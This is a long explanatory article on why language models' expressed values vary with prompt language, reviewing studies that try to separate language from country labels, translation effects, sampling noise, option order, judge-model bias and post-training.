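# Separating language from culture, country and diaspora when explaining the values a language model expresses

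## What could make a model's values differ from one language to another?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. The text is in many languages, so one program can converse in Arabic or Hindi as well as in English. People ask these programs for facts, but also for opinions and advice, such as whether to obey a bad rule, what to teach a child, or how far to trust a stranger. The answers to such questions sometimes change with the language of the question. Many researchers have interpreted this change as cultural, with Arabic bringing out Arab values and Chinese bringing out Chinese ones. That may be right in some cases, but it is hard to check because a good deal besides culture changes with the language.

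The language of a prompt can change whether a model answers differently when playing people of different nationalities. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They told it to respond as a Saudi or as an American to the statement that nobody should ever break an organisation's rules. The Saudi characters agreed more strongly than the American ones in English, but the two answered alike in Arabic.

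There are at least seven explanations for a result like that:

- The Arabic sentence may not mean quite what the English one means. A slightly softer word for "never" would be enough.
- It could be chance. Most models vary their answers from one try to the next (JEV barely does, so chance of this kind is an unlikely culprit here).
- The people who wrote the model's Arabic text live in different countries from the people who wrote its English text.
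- The kind of text may differ. If one language's share is heavy on official notices and another's on forum arguments, rules will look different in the two, whatever the populations think of them.
- Some of the Arabic text began life in English, and a translation mostly carries the values of the original author.
- The developer gave the model further training in how to answer, and that training may have taken hold better in one language than in the other.
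- The language is itself a clue to who is asking. An American who fills in a questionnaire in Arabic is an unusual American, and the model's answer may shift accordingly.

Only the explanation based on the writers' countries comes close to justifying a claim like "in Arabic, the model has Saudi values", and even then the writers would have to be Saudi. The other explanations are confounds, which are causes that change together with the one a researcher wants to study, so their effects can't be told apart.

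### Languages, countries and the people who write

Languages such as Arabic and German consist of national, regional and social varieties, including Egyptian Arabic, Austrian German and the slang of one generation. A country is a territory with a government, and the big value surveys draw their samples by country. Culture is harder to define. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) uses a common definition, the way of life of a group of people that sets it apart from other groups. A culture includes the group's values, which are what it holds to be good, important or forbidden. A diaspora is made up of people who live outside the country they or their ancestors came from and keep ties to it.

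A language's speakers, meaning everyone who uses it, also differ from its writers, meaning here the people whose text in that language reached a model's training data. The writers are a much smaller and less typical group.

People who speak the same language often live in different countries and cultures. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a health question in Spanish might come from a physician in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca in Mexico, or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people have different beliefs about health even though they share a language.

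Formal Arabic text leaves out some Egyptian opinion and includes a lot that is not Egyptian. Arab countries share Modern Standard Arabic as a formal variety, and Egyptians do not use it in their daily dealings, as AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. Some Egyptians also post their opinions online in English.

### Two stages of training

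Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a huge collection, the corpus, from the text before it, by adjusting its internal numbers. Developers don't specify any values at this stage, but to predict well, the model has to pick up patterns in what people praise and condemn. Those patterns can differ between the Arabic and English parts of the corpus.

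After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers post-train it. They give it examples of good answers, and then usually reward it for answers that human raters or other models score highly. In doing so, they also push it toward some values and away from others.

Post-training examples can affect a model's answers even when the language stays the same. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 Arabic prompts on sensitive subjects such as religion, family and honour. Native speakers from five Arab regions rated models' replies for cultural fit, and the researchers trained a scoring program on those ratings. When they replaced culturally aware post-training examples with culture-neutral ones, the fit got worse for every model they tried, and most of all for the Arabic-focused one. So an answer in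 Arabic depends partly on who chose the post-training examples, wherever that person lives.

### Two questionnaires

To say whose values a model's answer resembles, researchers need a record of what people think. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run national sample surveys with a common questionnaire in over 90 countries since 1981, according to the European University Institute Library. The latest complete wave dates from 2017 to 2022. Respondents say, for example, whether most people can be trusted, how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10, and whether it would be good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections.

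The World Values Survey defines a country's population as adults who have lived in private households there for the past six months, regardless of nationality, citizenship or language. A Moroccan who has settled in France therefore belongs to the French population, and her answers can't count toward Morocco's average, even if she writes in Arabic every day. The survey also requires national teams to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so one country's average can combine answers given in several languages.

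The other common instrument is the 2013 Values Survey Module of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions with five-point answers, such as how important it would be to have a job that family and friends respect. Fixed formulas turn the answers into six scores: power distance (roughly, how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

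Asseri and Asseri report that the module's manual allows comparisons only between samples that match on everything except nationality, and rules out comparing new scores with the published ones. Users of language models have often ignored this warning. Each score also contains a constant that the researcher chooses, and nobody has published the constants behind the country scores, so the distance between a model's score and Saudi Arabia's is not meaningful. Asseri and Asseri instead compared the model's Saudi answers with its American ones, which cancels the constants.

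### The standard test

Researchers translate items from a value survey, give them to a model in each language, and compare the model's answers with those of people in one country where that language dominates. If the model's answers in Arabic are closer to Egyptians' answers than its answers in English are, researchers usually conclude that Arabic brings out Egyptian values.

AlKhamissi and colleagues chose 30 questions from the World Values Survey, had ChatGPT write four phrasings of each, translated these into Arabic by machine and had native speakers correct the translations. They picked 303 respondents from each of the survey's Egyptian and American samples, matched on sex, age, class, education and marital status. Each prompt told the model to answer as one of these people, such as a married, lower-middle-class man of 46 from Fayoum, Egypt, with higher education. The model answered each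 phrasing five times, and they used the most frequent answer.

The result of such a test is an alignment score, a number for how closely the model's answers match those of the surveyed people. On questions with ordered options, AlKhamissi and colleagues gave partial credit:

credit = 1 − |model's option − respondent's option| / (number of options − 1)

With four options, a model that picks 2 where the respondent picked 4 earns 1 − 2/3, or a third of a point. The score is the average over all people and questions, times 100. It excludes every case in which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, because identical answers can't distinguish the two countries. Instead of comparing the model with individuals, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, take each country's most common answer to every question and measure the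 model's overall distance from those answers, which hides how divided the country is.

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, matched Egyptian respondents about three points better in Arabic (50.15) than in English (47.08), as the cultural reading predicts. But even in Arabic, it matched American respondents much better (63.77). Other models' results went against the prediction. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta trained mostly on English, matched Egyptians worse in Arabic (44.67) than in English (47.95). mT0-XXL, whose training data had a more even mix of languages, matched Americans over four points better in Arabic than in English, which is hard to explain by culture.

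The prompts also named Egypt in both languages, so a country label (words that name a country or nationality) was always present. The three points therefore measure what Arabic adds for a model already instructed to be Egyptian.

The test is still used, now on larger scales. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 items from both questionnaires to ten models in 11 languages. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 WVS questions. It pairs Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, but French only with Canada. The Arabic pairing improves on using one country per language, because a single set of Arabic answers cannot match three countries that disagree.

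### What the test takes for granted

AlKhamissi and colleagues deserve credit for writing down the two assumptions that most users of the test leave unsaid.

One possible explanation is that a language can stand for its dominant culture. Several cultures may share a language, but on this account people tend to give one of them most of the weight, as with French from France and French from Senegal. It may well be true that people pay more attention to one culture, but that would not show that the text in a corpus comes mainly from that culture, or that a model's answers follow it. One suggested remedy is to write prompts in a local dialect, which could ease the problem if the model has seen enough of the dialect.

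The other assumption is that a culture writes mostly in one language. If it doesn't, a country's opinions are spread across several parts of the corpus, and the English answer may already contain some of what the researchers hope to find in the Arabic one. They also give a counterexample to this assumption themselves, the Egyptians who write online in English.

Researchers warned against treating language as a stand-in for culture before most of the studies that do so appeared. Hershcovich and colleagues wrote in 2022 that language and culture "are not interchangeable terms". They argued that nothing justifies the belief that English carries a single set of norms, and that the Nordic countries have a fairly uniform culture in several languages. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models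 and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used proxies, which researchers measure in place of culture itself. Region was the proxy in 37 papers and language in 35, while 17 used both. Adilazuarda and colleagues asked authors to name the proxy they use, but did not ask them to give up proxies.

Bui and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why language stays so popular. Every prompt has a language, but users rarely mention in a prompt where they live or what they believe.

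### From a population to an answer

The standard test uses a model's answers to infer a population's values. Some members of the population write, developers collect part of that writing into a corpus and train a model on it, and the model answers a prompt. The answer reveals the population's values only if every step preserves them, and other influences can enter at each step.

A country's population differs from the people who write in its language. People with schooling and a good internet connection write more than people without. Emigrants write in their home language from abroad, foreigners write in it too, and part of the population writes in another language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that, averaged over their four models, the match with respondents improved as the respondents' class and education rose. This fits the pattern but doesn't prove that the writers are the reason,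 since post-training could favour the same groups.

A corpus contains only a selection of what people write in a language. Hershcovich and colleagues cite an analysis of C4, a large collection of English web pages, which found that it leaned toward US government sites and mainstream American media. Its filter for obscene words also removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities. Selection also determines the kinds of text in a corpus, which can include translations of authors who may never have met a speaker of the language.

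Besides the training corpus, post-training and a model's skill in each language can affect the values it expresses. Xu and colleagues declined to use language as a proxy partly because of differences in skill. LLaMA3 matched Chinese respondents less closely when prompted in Chinese than in English, which they attributed to its weak Chinese. A low alignment score in such a case may reflect poor fluency more than different values.

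Finally, differences can arise when the model produces an answer, through the wording of the question, chance and clues about the asker. Adilazuarda and colleagues warn that models react to details of phrasing and format that have nothing to do with culture. In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Piper (2025) asked which qualities children should learn at home. ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese, and tolerance and respect first in English. DeepSeek, a model from China, consistently chose tolerance and respect in Chinese, which counts against the obvious cultural explanation that ChatGPT's answer reflects what Chinese texts prize. Piper also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes reasoned in English before it replied in the user's language. If that is common, the language that shapes the answer may differ from the language of the prompt.

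### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a woman in Cairo asks a model for advice in Arabic, and then asks again in English. The switching question is what changes between the two answers. It concerns an effect, so an experiment can answer it by keeping the request the same, varying the prompt language, and repeating the test often enough to rule out chance. Whose values the Arabic answer carries is a question about origin. Even the most precise measurement of the switch can't answer that, because almost every confound in the chain could produce the same switch.

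*Claude's values across models and languages*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, examined a sample of 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users had asked the company's Claude models for something subjective. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed, Anthropic found that Claude leaned toward warmth and deference in Arabic, and toward rigour and caution in English. Different people wrote the Arabic and English requests, so the study is not quite an experiment, and Anthropic grants that subtler signs of age, profession or region may also play a part. Still, the results are good evidence that language affects the responses users get.

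Anthropic says it does not yet know why a model's values differ between languages. The possible causes it lists include the amount of training text in each language, the kind of text (some languages may have more professional writing), and how well training for consistent values works where data is scarce. None of these explanations depends on Arabic speakers valuing warmth more than English speakers do.

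What counts as a confound depends on the researcher's question. A researcher might ask how a model's answers change when a woman in Cairo switches languages, or whether its Arabic answers reflect Egyptian values. A badly translated survey item undermines both studies, because real users don't write in the researcher's clumsy Arabic. Translated text in the training corpus is a confound only for the second question. It helped shape the model she uses, so a measure of what changes when she switches languages should include its influence.

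## Do models really answer differently, or is it noise and translation?

Anthropic's study of Claude conversations is the largest body of evidence that answers change with the language. It sampled about 5,000 conversations for each of three Claude models in each of 20 languages. Anthropic had Claude read each conversation and mark which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, the reply expressed. It then used a statistical procedure to combine values that tend to appear together into four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (roughly, admitting uncertainty versus delivering a polished result).

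Replies in different languages differed most on two scales, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Dutch replies leaned most toward candour, and Indonesian replies leaned most toward execution. For example, Anthropic says that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, may come away with different ideas of how good it is.

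The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after adjusting for task, topic and users' values, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. This figure measures how well the axes summarise the conversations, not how much language matters. The differences between Claude models give a better sense of scale. The largest that Anthropic reports is Opus 4.7's lean toward caution, 0.24 standard deviations from the overall average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of that model's conversations fall on the cautious side of the average, instead of half. A shift of that size between languages would be easy to miss in one conversation, but could add up over many.

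In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, with no cultural clues. They put these to five smaller models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They then translated the answers into English and used a judge model (a language model that grades or classifies text) to identify which of six cultures each answer reflected. The judge usually picked the culture associated with the original language, even though it was given only English text.

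This is decent evidence that the content of the advice changes, but weaker evidence that the values do. An answer that gave prices in rupees would look Indian whatever it recommended. The judge also had to choose from six cultures that matched the six languages one to one, which left little room for answers that didn't reflect any particular culture.

Jain and Chopra also checked whether a meaningless change to a prompt would affect answers as much as changing its language. On a separate test of cultural facts, one model's accuracy differed clearly between languages (a test statistic of 45.5, where larger values mean bigger differences between groups). When they instead added random strings of characters to the questions, accuracy barely differed from string to string (1.02). This is a useful check, but random characters are a weak comparison because a model can ignore them, unlike a reworded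 question.

Other researchers have found that answers change little between languages. Piper paid human translators to put 15 questions into five languages and asked each one three times. Most answers were very similar across languages, especially on gender equality and domestic violence. One exception was that DeepSeek, when asked in Chinese about joining a protest, tried to talk the user out of it, while ChatGPT did not. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used 239 political statements in five European languages and found very few significant differences. That result covers only the six of its 15 models that passed a screening for stable answers. The screening may partly explain the result, since a model whose answers change when a question is reworded will probably also answer differently when the question is translated.

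### How large a difference has to be

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer per language is nearly worthless. Taking the most probable answer removes the randomness but can give an untypical result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared the two approaches on World Values Survey items, letting the models reason before they answered. On a measure of squared distance, a small Mistral model differed from Americans by 0.022 with many sampled answers, but by 0.188 with the most probable answers. Germans and Iranians differ by only 0.069 on the same measure. Libovický recommends dozens of samples.

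Repeating a question doesn't show whether the answer depends on its wording. A model may give the same answer 50 times and change it when someone rephrases the question. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some models' answers to survey items changed with the capital letter in "God" or the spelling of "organisation". A sensible rule is therefore to count a difference between languages as real only if it exceeds the difference between paraphrases in one language.

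To illustrate the rule, suppose a researcher asks a model whether children should always obey their parents, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). She writes four English versions, asks each 50 times, and gets averages of 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. Four independent Arabic translations give 3.3, 3.5, 3.7 and 3.9. The Arabic average is higher, 3.6 against 3.3, but rewording the English alone changed the answer by up to 0.6, so the gap of 0.3 does not count as a difference between languages. With only one version per language, she might have reported that Arabic was 0.9 higher (3.9 against 3.0) or 0.3 lower (3.3 against 3.6).

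Suppose another question gets the same English averages, but 4.2, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6 in Arabic. The gap is now 1.1, and even the lowest Arabic average is above the highest English one, so this difference counts.

For a whole questionnaire, the average shift between languages has to exceed the average shift between paraphrases, which is smaller than the shift on a single question because wording effects partly cancel out over many items. In the obedience example, the four averages in each language have a standard deviation of about 0.26. The mean of four is uncertain by 0.26/√4 = 0.13, and the gap between two such means by √(0.13² + 0.13²), or about 0.18. Over 40 unrelated questions with the same spread, the uncertainty of the average gap falls to 0.18/√40, or about 0.03. So if Arabic is 0.3 higher on average across all 40, wording noise is not a plausible explanation, although it could easily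 explain a gap of 0.3 on any one of them.

*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) includes a control that compares the effects of translation and rewording on models' written reasoning. For every model and dataset, the reasoning agreed more closely between two English versions of a question than between an English version and a translation. The study did not measure values.

### Are survey answers stable at all?

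Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a more basic doubt, because they found that changing only how a question is presented can shift a model's answers as much as a typical cultural difference. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reversed the list of options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

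The answer options also affect what a model says. GPT-4o favoured some countries when it had to choose between saving lives in one country or another, but when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, it chose that every time. When they told models which country to answer for, using a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to about twice as much.

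These results weaken some claims more than others. The claim that a model's Arabic answers resemble those of Egyptians depends on exactly where the answers fall on the scale, so reversing the options undermines it if the answers move. The claim that Arabic and English answers differ could still hold, because a format effect that is equally strong in both languages cancels out. Khan and colleagues did not compare languages, so their experiments don't show whether the effect is equally strong in both. They don't regard such evaluations as fundamentally invalid, but they recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance, to make it harder to pick the format that gives the nicest result.

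### Survey items that change meaning in translation

If a translator renders "obey" with a word closer to "respect", agreement will rise and the model will appear to hold different values in that language. The traditional check is back-translation, which means translating the item back into English and comparing it with the original. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used this check on its scenarios. The wording matched well in almost every language but noticeably less well in Zulu, although the meaning stayed fairly close.

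Back-translation catches gross errors. It is worse at catching problems with tone, because a translator will often turn a stiff or slightly odd sentence back into normal English. Using several independent translations is a better test, because they are unlikely to share every mistake.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) ran that test with the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that gives an economic and a social score. Five models answered it in English, Spanish and French, four times each. With the official translations, 13 shifts between languages were robust, meaning they did not depend on a handful of statements. The 11 most robust shifts were also more than twice their run-to-run standard deviations.

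They then replaced the official translations with machine translations, which changed the wording of 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. Twelve of the 13 shifts stayed robust and kept their direction. The thirteenth, Mistral Large's move to the economic left in Spanish, shrank from 1.7 to 1.2 units and was no longer robust. A small difference between Qwen-2.5's Spanish and French scores, which had not been robust with the official translations, reversed.

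Before looking at any answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues also marked ten Spanish statements whose meaning seemed to have changed in translation. Leaving these out did not reverse any robust shift between Spanish and English. So translation affected the size of some differences but probably did not create most of them.

Their French results also count against translation as the main cause. Answering in French moved GPT-3.5 almost five units to the economic right of its English position, but moved GPT-5.2 nearly two units to the left. A mistranslation would probably push most models the same way. These opposite shifts are also hard to explain by French culture.

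Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language in which models reasoned without translating the question. They gave nine models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in one language or the other, in every combination. Changing the reasoning language moved the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, and changing the dilemma's language moved them by 3.5. The ratio stayed roughly two to one when they repeated the experiment with dilemmas translated by Google Translate instead of language models. A model's verdict can therefore change even when the English dilemma stays the same. But to get reasoning in Chinese, they told the model to be a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so part of the effect may come from the identity rather than the language.

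### Rating scales, refusals and the order of options

Some people avoid the ends of a rating scale and others favor them, and a model's habits might differ by language. If it tends to choose 4 in Hindi where it would choose 3 in English, it will look more religious, more trusting and more obedient in Hindi all at once. Paraphrasing the question won't expose this, because the habit affects every version, and averaging over 40 items won't expose it either.

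Control items can help show whether a difference between languages has the cause researchers suspect. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral judgements in nine languages on 15 short stories in which the quality of a country's institutions should matter, and on nine control stories in which it should not. The languages differed no more on the 15 than on the controls. Without the controls, the differences could have been mistaken for effects of people's experience of corruption or weak courts. Researchers can also reverse some statements, so that a general habit of agreeing raises the value score on some items and lowers it on others. In *Measuring the Machine*, models gave noisy and unstable answers on 10-point scales, which the World Values Survey uses for several questions.

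Refusals can distort a comparison because they remove only some of the answers. On borderline questions, Piper's models refused one or two times out of three in English, and often in French, but generally not in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. The English average then covers only the times the model answered.

Some researchers record missing answers as the middle option, which can be worse. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, scored every unreadable answer as a 3 on a five-point scale. When they asked for answers in Chinese, 24% of one Llama 2 model's replies were unreadable. If its readable answers hypothetically averaged 4.5, the recorded score would be 0.76 × 4.5 + 0.24 × 3, or about 4.1. The model would seem more moderate in Chinese only because it had failed to follow the format. They noticed the problem and had the two worst-affected models answer Chinese prompts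 in English, which creates a different mismatch. The remedy is to report refusals and unreadable answers separately for each language, and to check whether adding a "don't know" option changes the result.

The order of the options may be the biggest problem. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produce a model's most common answer to a question. On value and opinion questions, consistency was 0.89 across paraphrases but only 0.33 across different orders of the options. They had turned off random sampling, so it can't explain the drop. Zhong and colleagues also found that shuffling the options changed one Qwen model's English answers by more than human answers differ between nations.

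Researchers need to present every order of the answer options, or a random selection of orders, in each language. If they use the same single order in both languages, and a model's preference for the first option is stronger in Hindi than in English, the comparison will show a false difference in values. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can reverse the options, remove the refusal option and paraphrase the questions automatically, so there is little excuse for skipping these checks.

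### Lower fluency

When a model handles a language poorly, its answers are more random, and random answers average out near the middle of the scale, so strong views look mild. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) found, on factual questions, that models' answers varied more in the languages where they did worse, and that combining several answers narrowed the performance gap between languages. Studies of value questions could check for this by sampling many answers in each language and comparing their spread as well as their average. If the Swahili answers are scattered over the whole scale, an average near the middle is little evidence that the model expresses moderate views in Swahili.

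In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models generally matched human moral judgements best in English, even when the researchers compared each language with judgements collected from its own speakers. A model that had absorbed each community's morals from its language should instead match Chinese people best when it answers in Chinese. Greater skill in English seems the more natural explanation, although post-training mainly in English could have a similar effect.

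### Models that judge other models

Open-ended answers avoid rating scales and lists of options, but they have to be interpreted, now usually by another language model. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight such judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Scores differed between languages by about half a point on a five-point scale, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, Italian and French near the bottom. The usual test of a judge, whether it picks the better of two answers, misses this problem because a judge can score both answers too high in Hindi and still rank them correctly.

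Hindi and Arabic are also the languages in which Claude appeared warmest. The overlap may be a coincidence, since marking whether a reply expresses warmth is a different task from grading its quality. It is still a concern because Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the marking, as The Decoder reports. Anthropic tested the marking for bias on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out that some remains.

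Judge bias is less of a problem for Jain and Chopra's result. Their judge rated Hindi advice below English advice in quality, whereas the bias that Zhou and colleagues found would push Hindi scores up. If their judge shares that bias, the true gap is probably larger than the one they measured. They also translated some answers in each direction between English and Hindi, and those originally written in English still scored higher.

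Translating all answers into one language before judging them removes the effect of the judge's preference for particular languages, but the translations may lose some of the original meaning. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* compared judgements of original answers with judgements of their English translations. The two sets of judgements agreed closely for most languages but less well for Zulu.

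Differences in reply length also make it harder to compare values across languages. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six languages and got replies averaging 266 words in French and 205 in German. Part of that gap arises because German often writes as one word what French writes as three. But if the French replies also say more, a judge has more chances to find a value in them. A researcher who wants to know whether Claude is really warmer in Hindi should compare replies of similar length and have a model from another developer label each reply in both the original and translation.

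## Which matters more: the prompt's language, the country it names or the model's developer?

When a model's Chinese answers differ from its English ones by more than noise or translation can explain, the cause could still be the language, where the model infers the user lives, or how its developer trained it. Researchers can't easily separate these causes using Anthropic's data from real conversations, but they can with an experiment. They can ask in Chinese without mentioning China, or ask in English for the view of a Chinese person, and see which changes the answers more. They can then give the same prompts to models from other developers.

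### Four prompts for each question

A crossed design tests every combination of two or more factors. With prompt language and country label as the factors, each question needs four prompts:

- English without a country (E)
- the local language without a country (L)
- English with a country (EC)
- the local language with a country (LC)

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested all four on eight models, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model gave a percentage for every answer option instead of picking one. For the country label, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a member of the target country.

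They then compared the model's percentages with those in the country's survey:

score = 1 − W / (number of options − 1)

W is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's percentages into the country's. A score of 1 means the two match exactly. The scores for China, averaged over the questions and the eight models, were 0.8124 in English (E), 0.8365 in Chinese (L), 0.8357 in English with the label (EC) and 0.8593 in Chinese with the label (LC).

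These four numbers give two estimates of the language effect and two of the label effect:

- language effect without a label: L − E = 0.0241
- language effect with a label: LC − EC = 0.0236
- label effect in English: EC − E = 0.0233
- label effect in Chinese: LC − L = 0.0228

The overall language effect is the average of its two estimates, about 0.024, and the overall label effect is about 0.023. The interaction is the amount by which the label changes the language effect:

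interaction = (LC − EC) − (L − E) = 0.0236 − 0.0241 = −0.0005

That is practically zero, so for China the language and the label help about equally, and their benefits add up.

If both effects are positive, a negative interaction means that the language and the label together have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. One would expect this if a model treats Chinese mainly as a hint that the user is Chinese, since the hint adds nothing once the prompt states it. It could also happen because the label alone already brings the answers about as close to the survey as the model can get. A positive interaction would mean that each has a larger effect when combined with the other.

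### Naming the country usually helps more

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran the largest experiment of this kind, collecting 332,640 responses from ten models. They published it in July 2026, but most of the models date from 2024.

In the prompts without a country, the researchers asked for the perspective of "a human". Without this wording, models switched between answering as people and answering as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time very important and sometimes not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any.

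For each question, they checked whether the model's answers rose and fell from country to country as people's answers do. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Prompting in the local language without naming the country gave an average correlation of 0.10 on Hofstede's six scores and 0.23 on the World Values Survey. Naming the country as well raised these to 0.28 and 0.38. But naming the country in an English prompt gave the highest correlations, 0.53 and 0.44.

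Switching languages changed the models' answers about as much as switching country labels did. Language still had a weak result because the changes it caused had little to do with how people in those countries differ.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also measured how closely the pattern of a model's answers to 23 survey questions correlated with the pattern in each country. They did not run a separate English prompt without a country for every comparison, but their American set includes one that asks for the view of a human, and its answers can serve as the English baseline for all the other countries. Averaged over the ten countries other than the United States, the correlations are 0.35 for English, 0.44 for the local language, 0.52 for English with a country label and 0.54 for the local language with a country label.

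The label adds 0.17 in English. The local language adds 0.09 without the label but only 0.02 with it. This interaction of −0.07 fits the idea that language serves partly as a hint about the country.

The averages hide some odd results. Without a label, German prompts matched Germans slightly less well than English prompts did (0.76 against 0.81). Chinese prompts also matched Germans at 0.81, far better than they matched Chinese people (0.38). A model's answers can therefore be closer to a country's when the prompt is in a foreign language than when it is in the country's own.

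Researchers should compare each set of answers with those of people in other countries as well as the intended one, and try an unrelated language as a control. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) includes a version of this control by testing prompts in Chinese as well as in English and each country's main language. If Chinese prompts brought a model's answers as close to Brazilians' as Portuguese prompts did, researchers could attribute little of the gain from Portuguese to its link with Brazil.

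Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar pattern with six models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. On Hofstede's scores, the models differed from China by an average of 37 points per dimension with English prompts and 32 with Chinese prompts. Adding a Chinese label reduced the difference to 26 points in English and 29 in Chinese, so with the label, the models matched China less closely in Chinese than in English.

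This support is weak, though, because the distances depend on the constants Luther and Brown chose for Hofstede's formulas. With different constants, an apparent move toward China could become a move away from it.

### Which part of the prompt is in Arabic?

A prompt usually contains a question and a description of who should answer it. Most researchers translate the two together. Asseri and Asseri varied the language of each separately in their test of JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. They put the description of a Saudi or American in one language and the survey items in the other, and also tested each language for both parts.

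They measured how much of the difference between the published Hofstede scores of the United States and Saudi Arabia the model reproduced when its character changed from American to Saudi. A share of 100% means that the model's answers shifted by the full difference, in the same direction.

| Language of the description | English items | Arabic items |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
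| Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Nearly all of the language effect came from the questions. Writing them in Arabic lowered the share by an average of 29.5 points (31.9 when the description was in English and 27.0 when it was in Arabic). Writing the description in Arabic lowered the share by an average of only 3.9 points, which could be due to chance.

The translation itself is a plausible reason the contrast weakens in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri used only the official Arabic version of the questionnaire, so they can't tell whether Arabic in general weakens the contrast or whether the translator's choices do. The contrast disappeared on the statements about never breaking an organisation's rules and about avoiding having two bosses. Testing several independent translations of those two statements would be a simple way to find out.

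Prompting in Arabic did not have the same effect as labelling the respondent Saudi, either. When the prompt described no respondent, JEV's answers in English were only 8% of the way from those it gave as American characters to those it gave as Saudi characters, and its answers in Arabic were 6% of the way.

### Why one study favours language

Liu and colleagues conclude that matching the prompt's language to the country works better than existing ways of steering a model. Much of the apparent disagreement with Rigouts Terryn and Bulté comes from how the two studies count.

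Their main evidence is that switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. These cover eight models, ten countries and three starting points: a plain prompt, a prompt with a country label, and a prompt with both the label and five examples of the country's real answers. This is good evidence that adding the local language helps, but not that it helps more than a country label, which would require comparing L with EC. Those two are almost tied for China (0.8365 and 0.8357) and Germany (0.8608 and 0.8607).

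The four cells can be put side by side:

| Study and country | E | L | EC | LC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues, China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Liu and colleagues, Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the two studies use different scores. Their results for China are roughly the same. Language and label both improve the match, and using both works best. For Germany, however, German prompts improve the match in one study and worsen it in the other.

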